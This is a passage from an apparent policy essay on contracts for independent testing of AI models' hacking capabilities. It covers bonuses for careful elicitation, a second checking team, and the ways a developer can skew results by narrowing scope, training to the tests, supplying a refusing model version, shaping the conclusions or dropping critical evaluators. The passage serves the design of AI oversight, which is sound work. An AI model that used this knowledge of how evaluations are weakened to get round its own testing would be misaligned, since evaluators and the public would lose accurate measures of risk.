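Chance also affects both numbers, so the referee pays the bonus if they differ by no more than eight. If all the tasks are equally hard, a careful first team earns the bonus about 95% of the time and a careless one about 36%. Being careful therefore raises the team's expected bonus by $59,000, slightly more than the $50,000 cost of elicitation.

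The check is much less sensitive to smaller shortcuts. If the first team did only two thirds of the elicitation, its results would usually still be within the limit. Repeating more tasks would help, but would cost more and reveal more of the developer's secrets.

The second team must also work hard, since two careless teams would both solve about 16 tasks and seem to confirm each other's results. It could earn a small extra payment for every task it solves that the first team missed, because a successful break-in is easy to prove. If the first team loses its bonus, the money goes towards future tests. Returning it to the developer would give the developer a reason to dispute good work, and giving it to the second team would reward that team for disagreeing with the first.

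### How the developer could still weaken it

The contract takes the bonus decision away from the developer, but the developer can still influence the result in other ways, such as by limiting the scope of the tests. Suppose it excludes web searches because the first version of the product won't have them. Both teams find that the model solves 65% of tasks, and the first team gets its bonus. A month later the developer adds web search, and the model can solve 90%. The second team had confirmed the first team's result only for the model without web search.

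The referee could instead draw the tasks at random from a large pool and require a new test after important changes. Truong, Wang and colleagues show mathematically in *Strategic Evaluation* that random draws discourage developers from training a model for a narrow set of tests. Random draws become less effective as developers see more of the pool. In one version of their mathematical model, where each round draws 400 tasks from a pool of 4,000, the upper limit on the harm from such training rises from 9% of its maximum after one round to 50% after ten. The referee would therefore have to keep adding new kinds of task.

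Limited access can mislead both teams in the same way. If the developer gives them a version that refuses most hacking requests, both may report that it solves 10% of tasks, although an attacker who got past the refusals could solve 65%. If the developer provides the model two weeks late, the teams may have time to run 4,000 attempts but not to prepare them well. The contract should specify the version and start the testing period on the day access works. The *FRONTIER Act* would require verifiers to describe any important limits on access in their reports.

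A report could go further and give the developer a worse score for whatever it withheld. Buck Shlegeris sees a difficult trade-off. If evaluators make their best guess about missing information, a developer with something to hide does better by hiding it. But if they assume the worst, their scores are no longer honest estimates. When the website AI Lab Watch marked Google down for disclosing little about its security, some Google DeepMind staff found the rating less credible. Publishing the best estimate alongside the score under the worst plausible assumption would preserve both kinds of information.

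The developer could also influence the written conclusion. The second team checks how many tasks the model solved, but most readers will remember whether the report called the model dangerous. The contract can reduce this risk by defining beforehand what the results mean, for example that a score above 50% counts as a serious hacking risk.

Non-renewal is harder to prevent. Suppose the first team makes a profit of $150,000 on each contract and hopes to test three more models. Careful elicitation produces a more alarming score, which raises the chance that the developer will drop the team by 30 percentage points. That costs the team $135,000 in expected profit. After adding the $59,000 gain from the bonus and subtracting the $50,000 cost of the work, the team is still $126,000 worse off. The bonus would have to be about $314,000 for the team to break even, and an evaluator that cared about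 money would then be weighing a large bonus against large profits from future contracts.

It would be cheaper to take the renewal decision away from the developer. The contract could cover four models from the start, and only the referee could end it early, for poor work or a breach of security. The problem would return as the fourth model approached, unless a fund chose the next evaluator or a fixed rotation required the team to leave. A rotated team may still hope for later work from the developer, so the fund would have to control those appointments too.

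Finally, a developer that expects bad results can decline to sign a contract. The *FRONTIER Act* would fine the developers it covers up to $1 million for each day they went without a required audit.
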